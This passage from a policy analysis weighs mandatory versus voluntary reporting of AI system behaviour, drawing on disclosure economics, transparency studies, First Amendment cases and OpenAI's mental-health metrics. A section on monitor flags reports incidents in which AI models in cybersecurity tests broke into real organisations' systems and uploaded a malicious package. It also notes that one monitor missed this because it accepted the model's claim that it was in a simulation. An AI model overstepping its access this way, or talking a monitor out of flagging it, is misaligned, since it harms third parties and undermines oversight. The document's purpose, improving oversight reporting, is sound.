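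| ARI | Proposal to Congress | Confidential quarterly filings; annual aggregate report | No |

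## Deciding whether to require reports or leave them voluntary

A report on how an AI system behaves is useful only if somebody would act differently because of it. That person might be a customer choosing between chatbots, an official deciding which company to inspect, or a manager at the developer who wants to avoid publishing embarrassing results. If nobody would act differently, requiring developers to publish the report only adds cost.

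### What a report is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI system it uses has deteriorated. Keeping a deteriorated system would cost the company 100 units, and switching would cost 20. Without a report, the company keeps the system because its expected loss from doing so is 10, which is less than the cost of switching.

Now suppose the developer publishes a report that catches 80% of deteriorations and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound systems. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 100 have a deteriorated system and 900 have a sound one. In the first group, 80 companies receive a warning, and in the second, 45 do. Those 125 companies switch, which costs them 2,500 in total. The 20 companies whose problem the report missed lose another 2,000. The average loss is therefore 4.5 instead of 10, so the report is worth 5.5 to each company on average.

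The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Average loss with the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Concealment halves detection, from 80% to 40% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| False alarms rise from 5% to 35% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Switching costs 70 instead of 20 | 10 | 0 |

Concealment removes more than half the value because the report catches fewer real problems while the false alarms cost as much as before. The last row is the most awkward for supporters of a mandate because a company that receives a warning ignores it. Of the 125 warnings, 80 are correct, so the company should estimate a 64% chance of deterioration. Staying then costs 64 on average, which is less than 70.

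People who use a free chatbot can switch in a minute, but a bank that has built its software around one model may need months, so a public warning will do little for it unless a regulator or the developer acts too. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford critique of proposed AI rules, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on other industries, that disclosure works best when readers can understand the information, act on it and verify it. They also expect performance figures to be more useful than facts about how the developer built the system, because researchers still don't know much about how choices such as training data affect behaviour. That counts in favour of the measurements discussed here.

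The basic economic argument for a mandate is that a developer has little reason to consider these benefits. If a report costs 1,000 to produce, it is worth producing once 182 companies like the one above would use it. But those companies get the savings, while the developer pays for the report and loses business if it reveals problems.

### Why companies might publish without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which sellers voluntarily reveal the quality of their products, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

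In a hypothetical market, five developers each know how often their chatbot flatters users against the evidence: 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of the time. Customers can't tell the companies apart, so they assume that a company that doesn't publish its figure is average, at 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% therefore gain by publishing. The silent companies now average 4%, so the one at 3% publishes too. That raises the silent average to 4.5%, and the company at 4% publishes. Only the company at 5% stays silent, and customers can infer its figure because it hasn't published.

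A mandate would add nothing if the market for AI worked like this, but the argument holds only if customers know that each company has the figure, publishing is cheap, and lying is risky. Everyone also has to agree on which figure matters, or a company can publish only the tests its product passes. Customers then have to notice when a figure is missing and conclude that it is unfavorable.

Most of these assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. In April 2025, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so its silence about GPT-4o's sycophancy was not hiding a bad score. Customers had no way of knowing that there was no test.

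Companies can lie with little risk because outsiders can rarely check their figures. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results and six compared one version with another, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system on sale was the one tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved the service through several different models. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which could discourage independent testing. The companies averaged 16.4 on a 37-point scale for how well they documented versions and changes. A single rater did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that no company let outsiders verify which system it had tested.

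### What companies have published voluntarily

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) was a direct attempt at voluntary reporting over time. At its launch in May 2025, it compared several models on four kinds of test: requests for banned content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI said the results came from a subset of its safety tests.

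OpenAI promised periodic updates but gave no dates, so no outsider could say that an update was late. It is hard to establish how often the company then updated the page. By September 2026 OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* consists of system cards and addenda, organised by release. Some of the addenda cover later updates to a model that is already on sale, which is better than publishing nothing about those updates. OpenAI does not say that the site replaces the 2025 hub, although it seems to serve much the same purpose. If it is the replacement, the company has largely gone back to publishing release by release.

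Some of these voluntary documents are very good. In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to handle sensitive conversations better, and published scores for the new version beside those of the August version. The share of replies that met its policies rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a mental-health test, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later. A mandatory report could hardly do better. But the public learned about the 0.273 score only when OpenAI had a much better one to put next to it. OpenAI has published declines as well, such as the fall in the sexual-content score in its GPT-5.5 Instant card, but it still decides which comparisons to make and when.

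Disclosure across the industry has been uneven and unstable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, a little above the 2023 average of 37. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, adding several on what happens after deployment, and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

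Transparency scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, whereas most should have been near the top if customers punished companies for withholding information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the theory that customer pressure encourages disclosure, since professional buyers are more likely than individual chatbot users to ask for missing figures.

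The index also shows how much voluntary requests can achieve. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and those companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Companies disclosed least on subjects including how people use the models and what effects the models have. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it was weakest.

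The most detailed evidence concerns what companies leave out when they publish. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected the public versions from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For eight of the pairs, the developer had also published an account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

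The accounts did not mention 252 of the 392 changes (64%). Even on a more lenient standard, which accepts an account that mentions only the general class of commitment, they omitted 118 changes (30%). Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The accounts omitted 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one revision, Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating", but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

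Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may just be keener on what they have added. The exact percentages also need some caution, because language models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, and the difference between 64% and 30% depends on that distinction. Because frameworks contain promises, the study is evidence about how companies report unwelcome changes rather than how their systems behave. I expect companies to report behaviour figures in the same way, and unwelcome changes in those are harder for outsiders to spot.

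These results also give supporters of a mandate reason for caution. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks publicly. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic voluntarily comes close to this by publishing marked-up versions, but it did so for only five of its seven revisions, and not for the largest, which had 86 material changes. A law on behaviour reports should likewise require the figures themselves, with any explanation given in addition.

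### Objections to a mandate

Six of the eleven people who wrote the Stanford critique, which makes the case against disclosure rules, also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which makes the case for them. Governor Newsom requested the California Report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, in September 2024. It takes no position on particular bills, but argues that AI companies have not settled on norms of transparency and that publication rules with clear standards could improve accountability, competition and public trust. Its motto is "trust but verify", which means using the industry's expertise but having somebody independent check the claims. The Stanford critique warns against rushing into heavy regulation before anyone has worked out whether companies can comply and agencies can enforce it. The two positions are compatible, and most of the objections below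 are about how to write a mandate.

Guha and colleagues point out that disclosure rules favour large companies, which can absorb the cost more easily. Securities law has lighter requirements for smaller companies, and an AI law could do the same or exempt them. Guha and colleagues also worry that a rule requiring a lot of manual work for each release would slow down updates, including those that fix faults. That is a good reason to require reports on fixed dates rather than as a condition of each update. Mandatory reporting also costs regulators money, because somebody has to verify the reports. For the largest developers, the extra work may be modest. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used real conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. A company that can produce such an estimate for a release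 can probably produce one every quarter.

A law might fix a metric before anyone knows which metrics are good. Guha and colleagues describe how the US government struggled with a far simpler task, listing its own uses of AI. Agencies disagreed about what counted as AI, and Customs and Border Protection left out its facial scanning. OpenAI made the related point on its 2025 hub that old tests stop showing meaningful differences between models as the models improve.

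The California Report partly addresses this problem by recommending that policymakers create ways to update the thresholds that trigger a duty, and to replace the underlying metrics if necessary. A legislature could apply this to behaviour tests by writing the duty to report into the statute and letting an agency revise the list of tests. Waiting for a consensus also has a drawback, because researchers need data from deployed systems to learn which measures are informative, and the companies hold those data.

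Once the law defines an adequate report, companies may stop publishing anything more. This is plausible because the big developers in the Transparency Index seem to aim for respectability and no higher. Anthropic's compliance framework is some evidence against it, since it follows the wording of SB 53 closely but adds an itemised changelog that the statute doesn't require. However, the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them. This effect would do the most harm if a mandate displaced fuller voluntary reports, but there are not yet many voluntary reports of repeated behaviour measurements to displace.

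Guha and colleagues worry that legislators may pass disclosure rules in place of rules that would address the harm directly, because disclosure is easy to agree on. Their example is environmental disclosure, a poor substitute for cleaner power or a carbon tax. If a legislature already knows that a behaviour is intolerable, it should prohibit it instead of requiring quarterly reports on how often it occurs.

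A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look for problems. In a 2012 model by the legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what companies already know, but companies investigate more under voluntary disclosure because they can keep quiet about bad results. The second effect can outweigh the first. This is the most serious of the objections because so much of what the public knows about misaligned behaviour comes from developers' own investigations. OpenAI, for example, built new tests by choice after its long-running model misbehaved.

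If the law requires companies to publish test results but not to run the tests, a company can avoid a bad figure by not measuring. The law can prevent this by specifying which tests companies must run and when. It can't do the same for exploratory research, because nobody can list in advance the tests that will reveal an unknown fault. Forcing companies to publish every worrying result immediately would also probably lead them to find fewer. The law could therefore exempt exploratory research from public reporting, subject to any incident rules that apply.

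Ordinary readers may ignore the figures or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Guha and colleagues cite California's ubiquitous cancer warnings and Europe's cookie notices as disclosures that people have learned to ignore. Incomplete reports can falsely reassure people. AI figures are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's 99.9534% and 0.273 are both shares of acceptable outputs, but the first describes harassment in typical conversations and the second came from a specialised test of mental-health replies. A headline writer could cite the first to claim that ChatGPT is safe, or the second to claim that it is dangerous. A company that writes harder tests will look worse than a rival with easy ones.

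Most people won't read reports on AI systems, just as most never read company accounts, but analysts do read the accounts, and share prices reflect what they find. Guha and colleagues think AI disclosures will work better where someone similar can interpret them, such as a doctor reading figures about a medical system. For general chatbots, journalists, researchers and corporate buyers would have to do this, but few do so now. A common format would help, as would a note beside each figure on how typical the test prompts are of real use.

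Together, the objections support a narrow mandate that covers a few large developers, requires a short list of tests that an agency can change, sets fixed reporting dates, and leaves developers free to publish more. They do not make a good case for relying on voluntary reports, which companies can start, redesign and stop as they like.

### What US law allows a government to compel

In the United States, a reporting mandate must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. How hard the mandate is to defend depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies.

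The easiest test for a government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass it.

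*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is the precedent that should worry drafters most. The California law at issue closely resembled a periodic reporting mandate. Twice a year, large social media companies had to tell the state attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, how they moderated them, and how many posts they had flagged. The court found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny because, in its view, they made companies take positions on contested political questions. The court rejected California's argument that the law merely required transparency, and the state later agreed not to enforce the provisions.

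The requirement to report counts of flagged posts fell along with the one covering definitions, because nobody can count hate speech without first deciding what it is. So a legislature cannot ensure that a reporting requirement survives a legal challenge just by asking for a number.

The next important ruling will come from the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes its property and is unconstitutionally vague. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the property is trade secrets. PPC Land (2026) reported that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, finding that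 xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

xAI appealed and presented its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against governments, has sided with California here. In the brief described in Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control. The level of scrutiny is still in dispute, and Lawfare considers drafting choices more important than many policymakers assume.

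A victory for California would make mandatory behaviour reports easier to defend in court, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. If xAI wins on compelled speech, courts could strike down even a requirement to publish a plain factual summary. A ruling based on trade secrets would matter less, since reporting how often a chatbot flatters its users reveals little about how the company built the chatbot.

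Whatever the court decides, simple counts of events in a company's own product are the safest disclosures to require. An operator can report how many crisis referrals its chatbot issued, or how many of 1,000 specified tasks ended with an agent exceeding its permissions, without expressing an opinion. A state would have a much weaker legal case for requiring reports of how often a chatbot spread misinformation or showed political bias. A company's overall judgement that its risks are acceptable is also harder to treat as purely factual.

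Some measures can require more or less judgement, depending on their wording. Answering "How sycophantic is the system?" requires a lot. A drafter could instead ask for the share of questions with known answers on which the chatbot abandons a correct answer after the user objects. That captures only part of sycophancy, but two people following the same instructions should get roughly the same number.

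Chan's proposal to measure models against the developer's own spec has an advantage here because the company chose the words. To limit developers' temptation to promise less, the state could define the behaviours that anyone can count and use the developer's commitments only for more contested subjects. The state would have to avoid dictating which contested subjects the spec must cover, or it would repeat the mistake that defeated the social media law.

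## Choosing what to measure and when to report it

Anyone drafting a requirement for regular reports has to list the figures to include. The five main candidates are all counts or fractions, so their meaning depends on what the company counts and, for fractions, what it divides by.

| Measurement | Numerator | Denominator | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies in production traffic (real use) | Replies that break a policy | All replies, or only those in relevant conversations | How often users meet a fault | Faults that the company's tools can't recognise |
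| Score on a fixed test set | Test replies that comply | All test replies | Whether one version handles the same cases better than another | How common those cases are, and any new kind of fault |
| Adherence to a model spec | Outputs that follow a provision | Outputs to which the provision applies | Whether the developer keeps its own promises | Behaviour the spec doesn't mention |
| Monitor flags | Agent tasks that a monitor flags | All monitored tasks | Misbehaviour in long tasks, including inside the company | Whatever the monitor overlooks, and all unmonitored work |
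| Incidents | Confirmed harmful events | Usually none | What the worst failures look like | Events that nobody found |

The denominator matters most for faults that appear in rare situations. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a user in a mental-health emergency, and a chatbot answers a tenth of those messages badly. The company could truthfully report that 99.999% of its replies were acceptable, or that 10% of its replies to people in crisis were not. The second figure is far more useful, and it doesn't improve when more people use the chatbot for homework.

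The second figure is also harder to produce, since a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain only about ten from people in crisis. To find enough of these messages, a company needs a classifier, an automated tool that labels conversations, and the classifier's mistakes affect the figure.

The company can include as many rare cases as it needs in a fixed test set. Outsiders can run such tests too, and can test parts of the product other than the model. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse. The testers also checked alerts to parents, which a test of the model alone could not cover. When they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more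 than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, no alert reached the parent.

Chan proposes measuring adherence to a model spec, which can draw on either real conversations or tests. Results from different periods may not be comparable, because the spec can change. If a developer adds a strict new rule, adherence may fall even though the system behaves exactly as before, so each report should name the version of the spec it used.

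### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced the October update described earlier, reports several of these measurements. The table below compares the update with the August version unless otherwise noted. A "bad" reply is one that did not fully comply with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, which is a broader category than a dangerous reply.

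| Subject | Share of weekly users showing signs | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | Test score, August version | Test score, October version | Fall in bad replies found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

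ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages of users into numbers of people: 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment, and 1.2 million whose conversations suggested suicidal plans. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

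The shares show how many people a fault could hurt, not how the chatbot behaved. The number of people a share represents also depends on how many people use the chatbot. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). An unchanged share of 0.15% would then mean more than 1.5 million people instead of 1.2 million.

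OpenAI also reported shares of messages, but did not always define them the same way as the shares of users. For suicide, the 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Readers therefore cannot combine the two figures to work out how many such messages an affected user sends. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the figures considerably.

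OpenAI's estimates of the fall in bad replies come closest to what a regular report should contain, because they describe the system's behaviour in real use. But OpenAI published only the relative change. Out of a million replies to people in distress, a fall of 65% could leave 70,000 bad ones if the rate started at 20%, or 3,500 if it started at 1%. A law should therefore require the rate itself for each period, from which anyone can calculate the change.

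The 65% fall for suicide and self-harm reflects both the new model and additional safeguards, whereas OpenAI attributed the other two falls to the model update. Around the same time, it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Only the combined effect matters to users, but the estimates are much less helpful to an engineer at another company who wants to know which measure worked.

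Each test contained more than 1,000 conversations, which an automated grader scored. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, as it did for the prompts in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, and warned that the error rates do not represent average use. Even so, ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from subtracting the 91% score on the suicide and self-harm test from 100%. But the test used hard cases, and the grader checked more than whether the reply mentioned a helpline.

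A model may improve by a different amount on a hard test than in real use. On OpenAI's psychosis and mania test, bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but the estimated drop in real use was 65%. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and about 80% in real use. The two figures were close only for suicide and self-harm, at 61% on the test and 65% in real use. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which left more room for improvement than typical conversations did. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

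Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found improvements of 39% to 52%. They compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the others.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Two clinicians who each labeled 80% of replies desirable at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). OpenAI did not publish a figure corrected for chance. With this much disagreement among experts, a score of 92% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides, and a later rise to 94% would be weak evidence that patients were better off.

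OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results for subjects the update did not target. Most improved, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The share of false answers on about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, a bigger change than chance would usually produce. The announcement about mental health mentioned neither result. A mandatory report should therefore cover the same list of behaviours each time, including those the developer was not trying to change.

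### The missing second round

OpenAI warned that its methods would keep developing, so "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". It had also just updated its Model Spec to make several goals on mental health more explicit. This comparison was fair because OpenAI ran the new tests on the August model as well, but the next one may not be if the standard changes again.

Three former federal officials criticised the figures in a commentary for Georgetown Law (2025). They said OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. Nor had it described in detail how it identified problematic conversations. They also found it unclear how independent the clinicians were. Above all, they objected that OpenAI had not committed to updating the figures regularly. They called for real-time disclosure, consistent criteria and measurements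 over time that would show whether harms were declining. Adler had made a similar complaint.

Their description of the figures as snapshots is fair for the user shares but less so for the test scores, which compared two versions. Consistent criteria seem more urgent than real-time disclosure, since a daily figure would be of little use if its definition kept changing. The point about updates has held up well, as Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published new user shares or new estimates of bad replies in real use by early December 2026.

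In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of potential harm to others. The results came from internal tests of difficult cases, and OpenAI again gave no starting points, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test it developed with more than 80 mental-health experts. The test usefully covers a wider range of conversations than the emergencies most earlier tests concentrated on, but it begins a new series instead of continuing the old one.

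In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Time spent doesn't measure what the chatbot told them. OpenAI had in effect published a different measurement each time, all on roughly the same subject. These releases would probably have satisfied a rule requiring only "regular information on mental-health safety".

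### Flags and incidents depend on the search

A company can use automated monitors to flag suspicious behaviour by agents. The flag rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, as several searches by Anthropic in 2026 showed.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents it had not known about. A faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet, and they had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

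The first search also missed some transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, Anthropic was gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found another set of runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

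If Anthropic had been publishing rates, the first search would have given about 21 incidents per million transcripts and the last about 0.008, roughly 2,600 times lower, even though the company knew of more incidents by then. The rate would have fallen because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. The share of transcripts flagged, 1.9%, would also have been a poor measure of misbehaviour, because only about one flag in 2.3 million corresponded to a separate incident.

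The total also depends on what is counted. The four incidents took place over seven runs, because one model attacked the same company in four of those runs. In another incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. A company could truthfully report four incidents, seven runs or a larger number of affected systems. If it reports "no others of similar or worse severity", there could still be any number of milder cases.

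Anthropic's classification of the incidents also changed. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had examined the three original cases in more depth and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An annual table of "alignment incidents" might have included none of these cases one year and all of them the next.

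Better monitors would reduce these problems without removing them. Anthropic tested whether some newer monitors would have caught the three original incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the malicious package because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The number of flags also depends on how much work is monitored. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring in August to most other internal work by its most advanced agents. A later rise in flags might reflect only this wider coverage.

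So a report on flags or incidents needs to state how many tasks the company searched, how it chose them and what it counted as one incident. It should also say when each incident happened and when it was discovered. A report for the first quarter of 2026 would have missed the January case, and Anthropic would have had to correct it in August. Treating such corrections as admissions of failure would discourage companies from searching old records, so drafters of a rule should expect revisions and make them routine.

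### What California stopped counting

Regulators of self-driving cars have already had to replace a popular but poor metric. For about a decade, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, when the car's autonomous mode was switched off and a human driver took over. The companies also reported how far they had driven, so journalists could rank them by miles per disengagement.

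Ranking companies by disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the self-driving system, was close to meaningless. In their reports for 2018, Apple had about one per mile and Waymo about one every 11,000 miles. But for part of that period Apple counted nearly every takeover. After it began counting only those it considered important, its figure was about one every 2,000 miles. Companies also drove in different conditions, and a car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in central San Francisco. A company that tests difficult manoeuvres will have more takeovers than one that avoids them. Cautious drivers who take over early also raise the count, even though they make the test safer.

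California approved a replacement for its old reports in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the change in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). One reason it gave was that the old reports had led to extensive overreporting of routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The DMV says companies must now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the new data also cover immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled.

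The federal government chose to count crashes instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order in June 2021 requiring manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash is much easier to define than a disengagement, and a company can't avoid one by telling its drivers to be less careful. But the order did not require companies to report miles driven along with the crashes, so nobody could turn the totals into rates without other data. Manufacturers also differed in how they learned of crashes. One whose cars transmitted data automatically would find more of them than one that relied on customers to call.

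NHTSA amended the order several times. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it dropped some minor ones, partly by setting a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for certain reports. Those changes reduced paperwork, but they made totals from before and after the amendment hard to compare. An agency that narrows a definition could avoid this by asking companies to report under both the old and new definitions for a year.

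Serious crashes are also rare, which limits what we can learn from a small fleet. If a company drives a million miles without one, its true rate could still be as high as about three per million miles (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Similarly, a developer whose AI agents have no serious incidents in 10,000 tasks has shown only that the rate is probably below three in 10,000, and even that assumes it would have noticed every incident.

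Monitor flags on AI agents resemble disengagements, because a more cautious monitor produces more of them, while confirmed break-ins resemble crashes. California's new list suggests a sensible compromise of collecting a few well-defined events that are more common than disasters but still matter for safety, along with the amount of activity. For agents, these could be confirmed cases of exceeding permissions, tampering with a monitor or using someone else's credentials, each reported per 100,000 tasks.

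### Releases or fixed dates

A law could require a report whenever a company releases a model, or on fixed dates such as the end of each quarter. Companies already write system cards at release, and reporting then gives users information when they start using a new system. If the company has to finish the tests before release, it can also fix any problems it finds before the model reaches users.

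The main argument against requiring a report before release is that companies are already hurrying through a complicated process. The deadline puts staff under pressure to finish the report on time at the expense of quality, and safety researchers may spend their busiest weeks on paperwork. I find this convincing, though it applies mostly to writing the report. A law could require companies to run a short set of tests before release and give them a month afterwards to publish the results with a proper explanation.

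Release-based reports also omit what happens between releases and any model that only staff use. Omitting internal models could become a serious problem if they are far more capable than public ones, since a model can do harm before the company sells access to it. Tying every duty to public release may also encourage people to think that the risk starts there. If reports are due on fixed dates, a law can cover any internal model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. The law could allow a delay of a few months so that the report doesn't reveal the company's next product.

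With fixed reporting dates, information may arrive late. If an update makes a chatbot worse on the first day of a quarter and the company has 30 days after the quarter ends to report, the public may wait about four months to find out. Meanwhile, readers would be relying on results from an older version. This delay is tolerable when versions change slowly and the safeguards have some margin, but GPT-4o received five major updates in a year, one every 73 days on average. If development speeds up, quarterly reports will be too infrequent.

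Quarterly averages would have hidden the Grok episode, and they can also obscure when a lasting change happened. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies in some category are bad for the first 60 days of a quarter, and then an update raises the rate to 4% for the remaining 30. If traffic is even, the quarter's average is 2%. If nothing else changes, the next quarter's average is 4%, which looks like gradual worsening even though the change happened in one day. Reporting each version separately, with the dates it was in use, would show when the change happened.

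The timing can differ by measurement. A company can run fixed tests in advance, so they suit releases and significant changes to prompts, filters or tools. Estimates from real use, monitor flags and measures of spec adherence in deployment need time to accumulate, so they suit a quarterly schedule. Companies should report serious incidents to the authorities within days and include the totals and any corrections in the next quarterly report. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour beyond its system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. A law would need to fix those criteria in advance, so that a company could not decide after seeing its results that it did not have to report them.

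## Keeping the figures comparable from one report to the next

Suppose a company reports that 0.09% of its chatbot's messages broke a safety policy in spring, and 0.07% in summer. The chatbot may have improved, but the figure could also have fallen because users raised fewer difficult subjects, the company changed the classifier that finds the bad messages, or the summer sample happened to contain fewer of them. The two percentages alone can't show which of these happened.

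### Changes in who uses the system

Suppose 0.04% of a chatbot's messages to adults and 0.10% of its messages to teenagers are bad. If the teenagers' share of messages doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 0.046% to 0.052%, although the chatbot's behavior toward each group has not changed.

Statisticians deal with this by standardising the rates. The company calculates a rate for each group, then combines the rates using the same group shares in every report. With teenagers fixed at 10%, the figure would stay at 0.046%. The company can do the same with languages, subjects or lengths of conversation. It should still publish the unadjusted rate, because more people did receive bad messages.

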